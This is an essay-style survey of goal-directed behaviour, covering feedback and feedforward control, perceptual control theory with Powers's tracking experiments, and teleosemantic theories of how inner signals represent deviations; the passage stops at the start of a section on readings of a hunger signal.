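# Goal-directed behaviour and the detection of deviations from a target

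## Goals, deviations and corrections

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards some end state and adjusts when something pushes it off course. Standard examples are a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched and a person looking for lost keys. Many writers also include a body that keeps its temperature steady and a machine that does the same for a room. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s over what these cases have in common, if anything. Much of the argument is about whether an agent must detect that it has departed from a target, or from the best state it could be in, before it can correct the deviation.

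A thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C. The air temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the system keeps near a *target*, here 20 °C. The 3 °C difference between the target and the actual temperature is the *deviation*, or gap. The thermostat contains a sensor, which measures the air temperature, and a *comparator*, which outputs the difference between the stored setting and the measurement. Macmillan's *Physiological systems are regulated to maintain homeostasis*, a textbook account of the same device, calls this output an *error signal*. An error signal is a state inside the system that varies with the deviation and drives the correction, here by switching on the furnace.

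A heating control's error signal can differ from the actual deviation in a room, because the device measures temperature only at its sensor. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C) in a living room with a roaring fire. The fire warms the sensor, so the furnace stays off, and somebody working in the study is uncomfortably cold.

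Oxford University Press's *Thermoregulatory Control, Fever, and Behavioral Fever* explains that a thermostat stores its setting in a physical state that corresponds to a temperature, not by keeping an object inside it at 20 °C. Turning the dial can therefore open a gap between the setting and the room's temperature, even if the room hasn't changed. The textbook explains fever in mammals the same way. Molecules called pyrogens set off events that raise the set point of the animal's temperature control. The animal's body is as warm as before, but that is now too cold, so it shivers until its temperature reaches the new set point. When the set point drops back, the animal sweats.

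### Feedback and feedforward

*Feedback control* is correction based on the measured result of what the system has done or undergone. Pearson's chapter illustrates its benefit with a car's cruise control. In a simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope subtracts 5 mph. A controller that does not use the speedometer can aim for 65 mph by fixing the throttle at 6.5 degrees. This works perfectly on a flat road, but on a 1% uphill slope the car slows to 60 mph and stays there.

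If the controller now sets the throttle, in degrees, to ten times the difference between the desired and the measured speed, the same slope slows the car by about 0.05 mph. On the flat, the car settles at about 64.4 mph, a small but permanent shortfall. In this simplest kind of feedback, the remaining error keeps the car moving, because at exactly 65 mph the difference would be zero and so would the throttle. Engineers can get round this, for instance by setting the reference slightly high.

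The more general limitation is timing. UC Santa Barbara's *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on process control, notes that feedback takes no corrective action until the controlled variable has deviated, so perfect control by feedback is impossible even in theory. *Feedforward control* avoids this limitation by measuring the disturbance and correcting for it before it affects the controlled variable. The slides use the example of a boiler drum, a vessel of boiling water that loses steam whenever another part of the plant draws on it. A feedback controller adjusts the inflow only after the water level changes, while a feedforward controller measures the steam going out and adjusts the inflow to match. Similarly, a heating system with an outdoor sensor could turn up the furnace as a cold front arrives, while the room is still at 20 °C.

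A feedforward controller needs at least a crude model of how the disturbance and the correction each affect the controlled variable, and it does not correct for disturbances it does not measure. Plants therefore normally use feedback as well, to correct the errors that feedforward leaves.

"Feedforward" has a broad and a narrow sense in the literature. *Historical Introduction*, from a Cambridge University Press textbook on control theory for physicists, applies the term to any control that acts independently of the system's state, and calls the narrower kind, as in the boiler, "disturbance feedforward". The cruise control that ignores its speedometer is feedforward only in the broad sense. The narrow sense is more relevant to deviations because the controller measures the cause of a deviation that has not happened yet.

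### Best state, set point and viable range

People often speak of "the goal" of a system without distinguishing between the best state, a stored set point and a viable range. The *best state* is whichever state scores highest by some standard, such as survival, comfort or cost. A *set point* is a target stored in the system and used in a comparison. A *viable range* is the range of states in which an organism survives.

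The human body normally keeps its core temperature close to 37 °C, within a small part of the range it could survive by either of two published estimates. Cambridge University Press gives the survivable range as 27 to 44 °C. *Goal-directedness* (2001), an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives a much narrower range of about 35 to 40 °C.

The best temperature within the range can also change. Lizards and fish sometimes develop fevers by moving somewhere warmer, and Oxford University Press describes experiments in which investigators prevented this by keeping infected animals in a cool place. Those animals often became sicker, and died more often, than animals that were free to warm up. So the best temperature seems to be higher for an infected lizard than for a healthy one. If the lizard's set point had not changed, its control system would have accurately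 kept it at the wrong temperature.

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the same distinction for devices. In a passage that Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019) reprints, he says that a perfect thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits and that those limits must correspond to the desired ones. A thermostat can meet one of these requirements very well and the other badly.

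A system can also keep a variable within a range without aiming for the best value in it. For example, a building's heating might come on below 18 °C and its cooling above 24 °C, with nothing happening in between. Even if the occupants are most comfortable at 21 °C, the machinery treats that temperature no differently from 19 °C or 23 °C, and the temperature varies with the weather until it reaches a limit. *Stratodynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper on layered responses in biology, describes the regulation of body temperature, blood pressure and glucose similarly. In this account, effectors, the parts that make corrections, activate as the variable crosses thresholds built into the sensing machinery, and the variable settles somewhere within a defended range. The paper leaves open whether any value is stored. Some physiologists go further and propose that certain variables have only a *balance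 point*, a value at which the variable settles because the processes acting on it balance there. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* (2019) contrasts this model with the set-point model for haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood.

There is a reason to expect organisms to work like the building, at least some of the time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) considers what it means for a mouse to survive an encounter with a cat. The surviving mouse may have its head turned this way or that, be warmer or cooler, and have two ears or one. Survival therefore covers a whole set of states, which Ashby identifies as those in which certain "essential variables" stay within physiological limits. Natural selection has removed the forms that could not stay inside this set. It can also favour animals that are nearer the optimum, so a mechanism that aims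 at the optimum is possible, but survival alone does not require one.

### Detecting and representing

A system *detects* a condition when it has an inner state that changes reliably with that condition. For example, a strip of two metals that bends as the air cools detects cooling. To *represent* a condition, the inner state must also have content, meaning that it is about something, and that content must be capable of being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an observation by the philosopher Fred Dretske that separates the two. In Dretske's strict sense, a state can indicate that the room is cold only if the room is cold, whereas a representation that the room is cold can occur in a warm room and be false.

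The sensor in the thermostat near the fire correctly detects the temperature of the air around it. Whether the thermostat misrepresents the house as warm depends on whether its state is about the house at all, a kind of question that theories of content try to settle.

A component whose voltage rises as a room's temperature falls below a target of 20 °C detects the deviation from that target. Further argument is needed to show that the voltage also has *descriptive content*, describing how things are ("the room is 3 °C too cold"), or *directive content*, specifying what to bring about ("warm the room"). Someone can therefore accept that a bacterium detects its own shortfalls but deny that it represents them.

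### Goal-directed behaviour and goals in mind

"Goal" is similarly ambiguous. Behaviour can reliably reach an end state, from many starting points and despite obstacles, without the agent having that end in mind. Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* make detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments suggest that they don't plan these routes, although they appear to scan the terrain and do so before setting off. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the spider follows a rule of thumb about the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of vision, which determines the direction it moves at each moment.

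Samir Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, distinguishes three contexts in which biologists talk about goals. One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about why living things in general seem to have purposes. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel both assumed that many kinds of process really are goal-directed, including physiological regulation, the development of embryos and whole-animal behaviour such as migration. They took opposite sides on what makes a process goal-directed.

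Researchers on animal cognition define goal-directed behaviour more strictly, as behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal, from states resembling beliefs and desires. They contrast it with instinctive behaviour, and their examples of instinct include the sort of behaviour shown by an insect flying towards a light, which is goal-directed by the standards of the older debate.

Evolutionary biologists use "goal" in a third sense. They write of organisms as if they were rational agents pursuing fitness, and may say that a worker honeybee eats the eggs of other workers because it wants the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha notes that the bee does not really want anything. "Goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour, and the term fits only when the organism's traits all serve one overall end. It does not fit an ant infected with a certain liver fluke,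 because the ant serves the parasite when it climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it.

Goal and function can differ even in a healthy animal. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright thought the goal of this behaviour was a roughly constant level of light, which can be tested with artificial lamps. Okasha suggests that the benefit is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Light would then be a *marker*, a feature that reliably accompanies a condition calling for action and that the organism responds to instead of the condition itself. In a tank where this correlation failed, an animal could correct every departure from its preferred light level and still be eaten.

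### Four questions and six accounts

Okasha describes one way of producing goal-directed behaviour that closely resembles how a thermostat works. The system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with its actual state, and then changes the actual state. He says that some goal-directed animal behaviour works like this and some does not. An argument against one part of this process may not apply to the others, so it helps to consider each part separately.

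1. Must a deviation occur before the action? Under pure feedback it must. The feedforward boiler acts earlier, and *Life in fluctuating environments* (2020) describes organisms doing the same, by sensing a cue in the environment that has in the past gone along with a later internal state.
2. Must the agent detect the deviation? A heater on a timer warms a room that has cooled overnight, though no part of it responds to temperature.
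3. Must detection be a comparison with a stored target? In a flush toilet a float sinks with the water and opens the valve. Its height varies with the gap, but no separate part takes in a stored level and a measured one and subtracts. (One could argue that the length of the float's arm amounts to a stored level.)
4. Must the target be the best state? A thermostat holds a wasteful setting as firmly as a sensible one.

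Six families of theory disagree about goals and deviations from them in animals, people and agents in general. Error-control accounts hold that a system has a goal when it keeps some variable near a target by correcting its own errors. Teleosemantics holds that the content of an inner state, including any content about what to bring about, depends on the biological or learned function of that state or of the mechanisms that make and use it. Represented-outcome accounts reserve the term "goal-directed" for actions that an agent performs because it represents an outcome, wants it, and believes the action will lead to it. Prediction accounts hold that a goal is a state the agent expects to be in, and that action prevents predicted departures from it. Dynamical and enactive accounts explain goal-directed behaviour by the organisation of the whole system, or by how a living body maintains itself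 in its surroundings, without positing an inner state that represents the gap between the current state and the target. Ascription accounts hold that a system has a goal when attributing one to it is the best way for an observer to explain or predict its behaviour.

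## Goals as targets defended by correcting error

The error-control account of goals came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and an intended one. Engineers had used such feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended the idea to animals and people.

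In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by what an outsider can observe, leaving aside the object's inner structure. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Otherwise it is random. Purposeful behaviour is divided into feedback and non-feedback, and feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba is non-predictive because it only follows the source it is reacting to.

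Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admit that this is vague, but they think some machines are purposeful in themselves. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself because its margin of error at each moment controls its steering. They call only behaviour controlled in this way "teleological". This removes an old objection to purposes in science, that a future state would have to cause a present action, because the torpedo's present error controls its steering even if it later misses.

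Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", which is hard to reconcile with their classification, since it includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their examples of that class include a snake striking at a frog and a frog striking at a fly. These strikes are so fast that nerve impulses probably could not get from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter them. Rosenblueth and colleagues justify the general claim by saying that some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. That is true of the snake, which presumably has to sense the frog before it strikes. But looking beforehand is only aiming, or feedforward in the broad sense, and the margin of error does not control the movement. A bigger problem for the claim is their example of a machine that is set to run into a luminous object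 although it is insensitive to light. That machine never needs to receive a signal from the goal, since somebody else can point it in the right direction.

One could defend the claim by looking at a longer stretch of behaviour. A snake that misses may strike again, and its aim may improve with practice as it uses each error to correct the next strike. The claim would then be about how the snake came to strike accurately, and a single successful strike would still involve no correction.

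The better argument for error control is that it explains how an agent gets the same result under changing conditions. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) takes up a point the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made in 1935. What happens when someone opens a door depends on the stiffness of the handle, the wind and the oil in the hinges as well as on the nervous system. Bernstein remarked that a trained runner's steps are nearly identical, yet ten identical sets of motor impulses would produce, at best, ten ugly and different steps. The nervous system must therefore vary its commands to get a constant result. To compute the right commands in advance, a brain would need the masses of the limb segments, the properties of the muscles and much else, whereas a feedback loop needs only the present value and the target. Yin adds that a thermostat relying on weather predictions could not control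 a room's temperature, even with a very powerful computer. This goes too far as a verdict on feedforward control in general, since process plants routinely use it alongside feedback.

### How the loop settles

Suppose a room would be at 5 °C with the heating off, and its thermostat is set to 20 °C. The heater runs harder the larger the gap. Call the actual temperature *p*, the target *r* and the unheated temperature *d*. For every degree of error the heater adds *K* degrees of warmth, where *K* is the *gain* of the loop. So

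*p* = *d* + *K*(*r* − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*Kr* + *d*) / (1 + *K*).

The room settles at (180 + 5)/10, or 18.5 °C, with a gain of 9, and at 19.85 °C with a gain of 99. The remaining error is (*r* − *d*)/(1 + *K*), which is 1.5 °C in the first case and 0.15 °C in the second.

This is *proportional control*, and it leaves a shortfall for the same reason as the cruise control that settled slightly below 65 mph. At 18.5 °C the heater adds 13.5 degrees of warmth, nine times the error, which is exactly what the room needs to stay at that temperature. In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) make this point about both people and machines. Where the environment resists, an error remains at equilibrium that is just big enough to keep the output going. The gain also determines how well the loop resists disturbances. If a cold night lowers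 the unheated temperature from 5 °C to −5 °C, the room cools by 1 °C with a gain of 9 and by 0.1 °C with a gain of 99.

A controller can eliminate the residual error by responding to the accumulated error instead of the present one. Suppose every ten minutes it raises the heater's output by half the current error, and the room responds at once. The error starts at 15 °C and the output at zero. After one step both are 7.5, and after two the output is 11.25 and the error is 3.75. The output continues to approach 15 as the error approaches zero. Engineers call this *integral control* because the output is proportional to the running total, or integral, of past errors.

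In the end the room is at 20 °C, the present error is zero, and the heater is still adding 15 degrees of warmth. So an error-controlled system can keep acting when it is exactly on target. It still depends on deviations, because without the earlier errors the total would not have built up.

A large gain can make the system unstable when there is a delay between measurement and correction. Suppose the proportional heater with a gain of 9 measures the room, applies the full correction, and only then measures again. The first error is 15 °C, so the heater adds 135 degrees and the room reaches 140 °C. The next correction is minus 1,080 degrees, and every swing is nine times as large as the last. No real heater could do this, but the arithmetic is the same for any loop of this kind. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, shows that the system becomes stable if the output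 moves only part of the way to its newly calculated value at each step. With a gain of 9, moving a tenth of the way takes the room to 18.5 °C in one step, but moving a fifth of the way makes it alternate between 5 °C and 32 °C indefinitely.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a similar fault in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they try to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A badly damped machine following a moving light fails in much the same way, overshooting to one side and then further to the other. Based on this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They offered an analogy but no measurements. Still, the error-control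 account explains this kind of failure well, since the patient has the right goal but corrects towards it badly.

### Controlling what is sensed

William Powers, a physicist who turned to psychology, thought psychologists had misread the cybernetic loop. In a diagram Wiener published in 1948, the arrow marked "input" is the reference, the signal that specifies the target, but many readers took it for a sensory stimulus. Engineers draw the reference as coming from outside because a person will set it. In an animal, Powers argues, processes inside the organism set the reference, and nobody outside has access to it. Yin adds that an experimenter can influence an animal's references only indirectly, for instance by depriving it of something it needs.

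The main claim of Powers's perceptual control theory is that a control system controls its input, what it senses, rather than its output, what it does. A thermostat varies the heating with the weather to keep the temperature at its sensor constant. Someone who studied only the fuel use would find nothing constant. Powers gives the example of a helmsman who keeps the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. An observer who assumed that the compass should show the intended course would wrongly record a steady error.

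Powers and colleagues had already proposed in 1960 that people consist of many such loops in layers. The lowest loops correspond largely to the spinal reflexes and act on the muscles. The output of a loop in the next layer is the reference for the loops below. It is not added to their force, because control systems with their outputs tied together tend to work against each other. Someone carrying a full tray might have a loop for keeping the tray level that continually resets the target positions of the arms, and the loops for arm position would in turn reset targets for the muscles.

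In this model, which was more a design than a finding, a higher loop sets a reference by activating a memory of an earlier perception, and the lower loop then acts to reproduce that perception. Some references must come from outside the learned loops. Powers and colleagues suppose that a separate system, present from birth, has genetically determined targets for certain physiological states. When those states are off target, the system reorganises the learned loops more or less at random until the errors shrink.

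### The tracking experiments

Powers published more solid evidence in 1978. In six demonstrations, a practised subject watched a cursor, a short horizontal bar on a screen, and moved a control stick. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's height to the sum of the stick's position and a random disturbance, smoothed to change slowly. The subject could sense the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute. Before the run, with the disturbance off, Powers measured where the subject was holding the cursor and took that position as the target.

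Subjects asked to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen let it stray by about 2% of full scale (root mean square), and their stick movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. Across the experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the stick was normally above 0.99, while that between the controlled quantity (in this task, the cursor's position) and the stick was normally below 0.1. This is surprising because the cursor was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. A researcher using a conventional analysis to find the stimulus that explains the response would have discarded the cursor as irrelevant.

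Powers estimated the size of the loop gain as at least 30, which by the formula above leaves about 3% of a disturbance uncorrected. The data also suggested that the output was proportional to the integral of the error, though he did not try to establish the exact function.

Subjects did equally well when Powers asked them to hold the cursor in "some other position" of their choice. They could also keep it moving in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance was off, the stick moved in the same rhythm as the cursor. When it was on, the cursor kept its rhythm, as far as he could judge by eye, but the stick's movements became irregular.

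In the fourth experiment, Powers altered the link between stick and cursor so that the stick had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the cursor's error stayed at about 2%. But the relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to compensate exactly for the new link. An experimenter who plotted hand movement against disturbance to learn about the person would have measured a property of the apparatus instead. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion.

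The last two experiments used four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in the opposite direction to the other two. Subjects could hold any one cursor steady while the other three wandered. With some prompting, most could also control more abstract features, such as the difference in height between two cursors or the alignment of three. Powers counts 16 such features, but a subject could control only one at a time. Every movement of the stick affected the whole display, so an observer could not tell from the movements alone which feature the subject had chosen.

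Powers used the *test for the controlled quantity* to find out whether a system controls a particular variable. In the 1960 version, the observer pushes on the variable that the system might be controlling, gently enough for the system to resist, and sees whether it stays where it was. The observer then tries as many other kinds of push as possible. In 1978 Powers added a statistical version, which compares how much a cursor actually varied with how much it would have varied if the hand movements and the disturbance had been unrelated. A score of zero means no control, and negative scores mean that the behaviour stabilises the cursor. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to zero on ten-minute runs.

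A further step is to block the subject's view. When a strip of cardboard covered the chosen cursor, the subject lost control of it, while covering the other cursors made no difference. This step distinguishes control, which depends on sensing, from the stability of a ball in a bowl, which has no sensor but still returns to the bottom after a push.

Powers applies the same analysis to an animal that has to press a lever *n* times for each pellet of food. If the animal is controlling its rate of feeding, its pressing rate should be *n* times the difference between its target rate and the rate at which free food arrives. Suppose the target is two pellets a minute. With no free food, the animal should press 20 times a minute if each pellet requires ten presses, and 40 times if each requires twenty. In the second case, adding one free pellet a minute should reduce the rate from 40 to 20, and adding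 two should stop the pressing. Powers says that observations agree with both predictions: animals press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and they stop when enough food is free.

These results show that people can behave as high-gain control systems and that the subject, rather than the apparatus, sets the target, but not that all purposeful behaviour works this way. The subjects were practised, the disturbances were slow, and Powers deliberately left out the fastest movements, so the analysis doesn't cover the snake's strike. He also warns against assuming that any given behaviour involves control.

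The experiments are less direct evidence for a stored reference. Powers defined the target as the value the subject held when nothing disturbed the cursor, and he says that his equations do not model the inside of the organism. Powers and colleagues had also conceded that the comparator is often only implicit, since some devices respond directly to the difference between two signals. But a subject who can switch on request between 16 features of a display, and hold several of them at a chosen value, must have something inside that differs from one case to the next, and it is natural to call that a reference.

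### Goals that do not exist, and behaviour that fits several

Philosophers soon attacked the 1943 paper. Among many other objections, Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that its definition of behaviour is so broad that a perfectly static object behaves if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is driven by a human being or by a set of mechanical sensors and controls.

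The most lasting objection from this dispute concerns goals that do not exist. Tugby, in *Teleology*, traces it to Richard Taylor in 1950 and to later work by other philosophers, including Israel Scheffler from 1959. On the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to some other object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. But scientists may search for a chemical element that does not exist. No signals come from it, and no one could reach it. In Scheffler's own example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and seems to be trying to get out, even if the door never opens.

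If the final condition never comes about, it is also unclear which condition the behaviour was aiming at. Tugby supposes that his baby son has sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. The crying might have been for milk, play or a cuddle, and would have sounded much the same in each case. If the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then under a theory that finds goals in patterns of behaviour, no fact, known or unknown to the parents, makes one of them the real goal.

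One reply is that the dog's goal is to get out because it would have left if the door had opened. Tugby illustrates a difficulty raised by the philosopher Lowell Nissen by imagining a deep freeze outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay, even though it had been trying to get out. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" would avoid this, but the definition of a goal would then use the word "goal". Tugby also suspects that such conditionals are true because of the dog's goal.

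The error-control theorist can give a better reply by placing the target inside the system. Tugby attributes versions of this reply to Frederick Adams and others, who hold that the feedback involves an inner representation of the goal and need not come from the goal itself. Suppose two rooms have heaters too weak to warm them above 22 °C, with one thermostat set to 30 °C and the other to 40 °C. Both heaters run at full power for ever and neither room reaches its target, so the two systems behave identically, but their targets differ because their settings differ. If someone warmed both rooms to 35 °C by other means, the difference in settings would explain why only the first heater switched off. An internal target also explains the case of the frost outside the cave, since the dog had one target while it pawed at the door and another after it felt the cold.

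In the example of the four cursors, the same stick movements were compatible with many targets, and disturbing the display revealed which one the subject was defending. Parents use a rough version of this test when they offer milk, then a toy, then a cuddle. The test cannot distinguish between two variables that change together unless a disturbance separates them.

When such a disturbance separates them, the system controls the variable it senses. Powers and colleagues accept this, writing that a control system can't know what is going on "out there" and only brings its own signals to their reference levels. They also describe a connection that lets a higher loop receive remembered signals in place of present ones, so that every goal it sets seems to be met at once, as in a dream. The loop would then have no error left to correct. But a hungry person who dreams of dinner has not got what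 they wanted, and the scientists looking for their element would not be content with a faulty instrument that seemed to show it. The reference level explains when the system will stop trying, but not yet how its goal can be something beyond the signal.

For that, the reference has to be about something, possibly something that does not exist. Tugby doubts that a thermostat's setting is literally about anything, and thinks that if it were, the theory would have reintroduced purpose under another name. Ward (2026) is more hopeful about directive states in general, meaning states that shape what a system does. Treating some of them as representations, Ward argues, helps explain how a system achieves a particular outcome while conditions vary, which is the role Powers gives to references.

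Circularity is also a risk. Garson observes in *Function and Teleology* that most attempts to explain representation in biological terms rely on function. On these views, a representation can be wrong because it can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Tugby explains functions as contributions to a system's goals. Anyone who accepted both accounts and also explained goals by inner representations would have a circular explanation. An error-control theorist can avoid this by explaining functions without mentioning goals, for example through natural selection.

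## Inner signals whose meaning comes from their function

Control theory can use teleosemantics to explain when an error signal is about a deviation, and so can be mistaken. A thermostat's error signal varies with the gap between the set temperature and the room temperature, but that alone doesn't make it about the gap, since a puddle's depth varies with the rainfall without being about rain. Teleosemantic theorists would say the puddle isn't about anything because it has no biological or learned function. Most of them explain functions by past selection, which avoids the circularity that threatened the error-control account.

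A theory of content might need functions to distinguish the causes that should produce an inner state from its other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why by considering a cruder theory, on which an inner state represents whatever causes it. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because paper caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. The theory rules out every other error in the same way. If a tumour made a well-fed animal hungry, its hunger would be partly about tumours.

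### Functions from a history of selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander defined a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that increased the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. A function in this sense is called a *selected-effect function*.

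A part can have such a function without being able to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none. A part may also perform its function only rarely. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The useful blinks are enough to explain why the reflex spread. A hunger signal could likewise give frequent false alarms and still work as selection shaped it to.

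A thing's history gives it a function only if that history involves natural selection or one of a few similar processes, such as learning. Larry Wright, the philosopher who discussed the migrating plankton, proposed a broader definition, in which a thing's function is any result of its presence that explains why it is there. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which a leaky gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it. Wright's definition makes poisoning people a function of the leak, which the restriction to selection and similar processes avoids.

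### From function to content

Suppose an animal's fat releases a hormone in proportion to the energy stored there. When the hormone level falls, certain brain cells become more active, which makes the animal look for food and eat. This activity is the animal's hunger signal. It has a selected-effect function because it led the animal's ancestors to eat when they needed to. Teleosemantic theories differ on how that function determines what the signal is about.

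In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on its *consumer*, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there really was danger, so the splash means danger. More generally, the content is the condition that the signal had to match on past occasions for the consumer's response to help that type of consumer spread. The consumer of the hunger signal is whatever makes the animal forage and eat. If foraging did past animals more good than harm when their bodies were short of energy, the signal means that energy is low.

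Neander's theory, which she intends for sensory and perceptual states, bases a state's content on the function of the system that produces it. A visual state means red if the visual system has the function of entering that state in response to red. The state also has intermediate causes, such as the light that reaches the eye, so Neander adds a condition to pick out the right one. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the red object, and not the other way round, so the state is about the object. If the theory extends to hunger, the brain responds to the hormone as a means of responding to the energy store, so the content is again that energy is low.

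The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two theories give different results. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. As a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. The brain state means red on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's it means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it, since otherwise no animal could see food as nutritious.

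For Shea, content depends on *task functions*. A task function is an outcome that a system produces across various inputs and conditions, and that has a history of being favoured by natural selection, being learned from feedback, or helping the individual organism survive. (Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but sets them aside because they depend on the designer's mind.) An inner state can represent a condition when its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system achieves its task functions.

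Shea's example is an imaginary machine that moves along a line. One of its inner states, *r*, varies with its position, and another, *t*, is fixed. The machine subtracts *r* from *t* to get a difference signal, δ, which controls its wheels. Suppose there is a charger at 10 metres and *t* is 10. At 4 metres δ is 6 and the machine rolls forward, at 12 metres δ is −2 and it rolls back, and at 10 metres δ is 0 and it stops. In one version *t* changes at random until the machine happens to recharge, which fixes *t* at its current value. Reaching the charger is then a task function that the machine has learned.

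If a fault makes *r* two metres too high, δ reaches zero at 8 metres and the machine stops short of the charger. Shea explains such failures as misrepresentation. Here the error signal δ misrepresents a deviation, the machine's distance to the charger.

### Describing and directing

The contents discussed so far have mostly been descriptive. Millikan explains the difference between descriptive and directive content with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be an inventory of what someone has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. If an inventory doesn't match what is in the bag, the inventory is wrong, but if a shopping list doesn't match, the shopper has made the mistake.

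According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the function of matching it to some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own job when that state of affairs holds. With a directive sign, the consumer has the function of making the world match the sign. Shea adds, as a test, that producing a directive state would be pointless if its condition already held, whereas the point of a descriptive state is that its condition does hold, or probably will by the time the animal acts.

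A single signal can both describe a situation and direct a response to it. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call has the directive content "come here and eat", because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It also has the descriptive content "here is food", because the chicks' response feeds them only if there is food where she is calling. Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. The chicks do not need to form a belief that there is food, combine it with a desire to eat and infer what to do. Millikan therefore thinks that these representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to a creature that can combine them. She suggests that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations, since an intention both guides an action and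 describes a future that the person can plan around.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that this idea, together with the core claims of teleosemantics, implies that every representation is pushmi-pullyu. If so, being both descriptive and directive would no longer distinguish a hen's call from a belief. One reply is that these signals are posited to explain how an animal adapts to its surroundings without inference, and that this reason for positing them doesn't depend on any particular theory of content. Millikan's theory would still face the problem, even though the reply preserves the case for positing the signals.

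Another question is whether the directive side is content at all. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) counts a state that shapes behaviour as a representation only if it could bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A motor neuron in the spinal cord has only one way of making its muscle contract, so it is a trigger and does not represent a command. By this standard, the hunger signal could mean "eat" in an animal that searches, digs or climbs for food depending on the circumstances, but it would be a trigger in an animal where it only ever opened the mouth.

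The standard depends on how finely one divides behaviour. A heart that beats 80 times a minute and then 90 might seem to have two ways of circulating blood. Ward suggests counting behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different, but concedes that this needs more work.

### Four readings of one hunger signal

The hunger signal could have any of four contents, and each sets a different standard for success.

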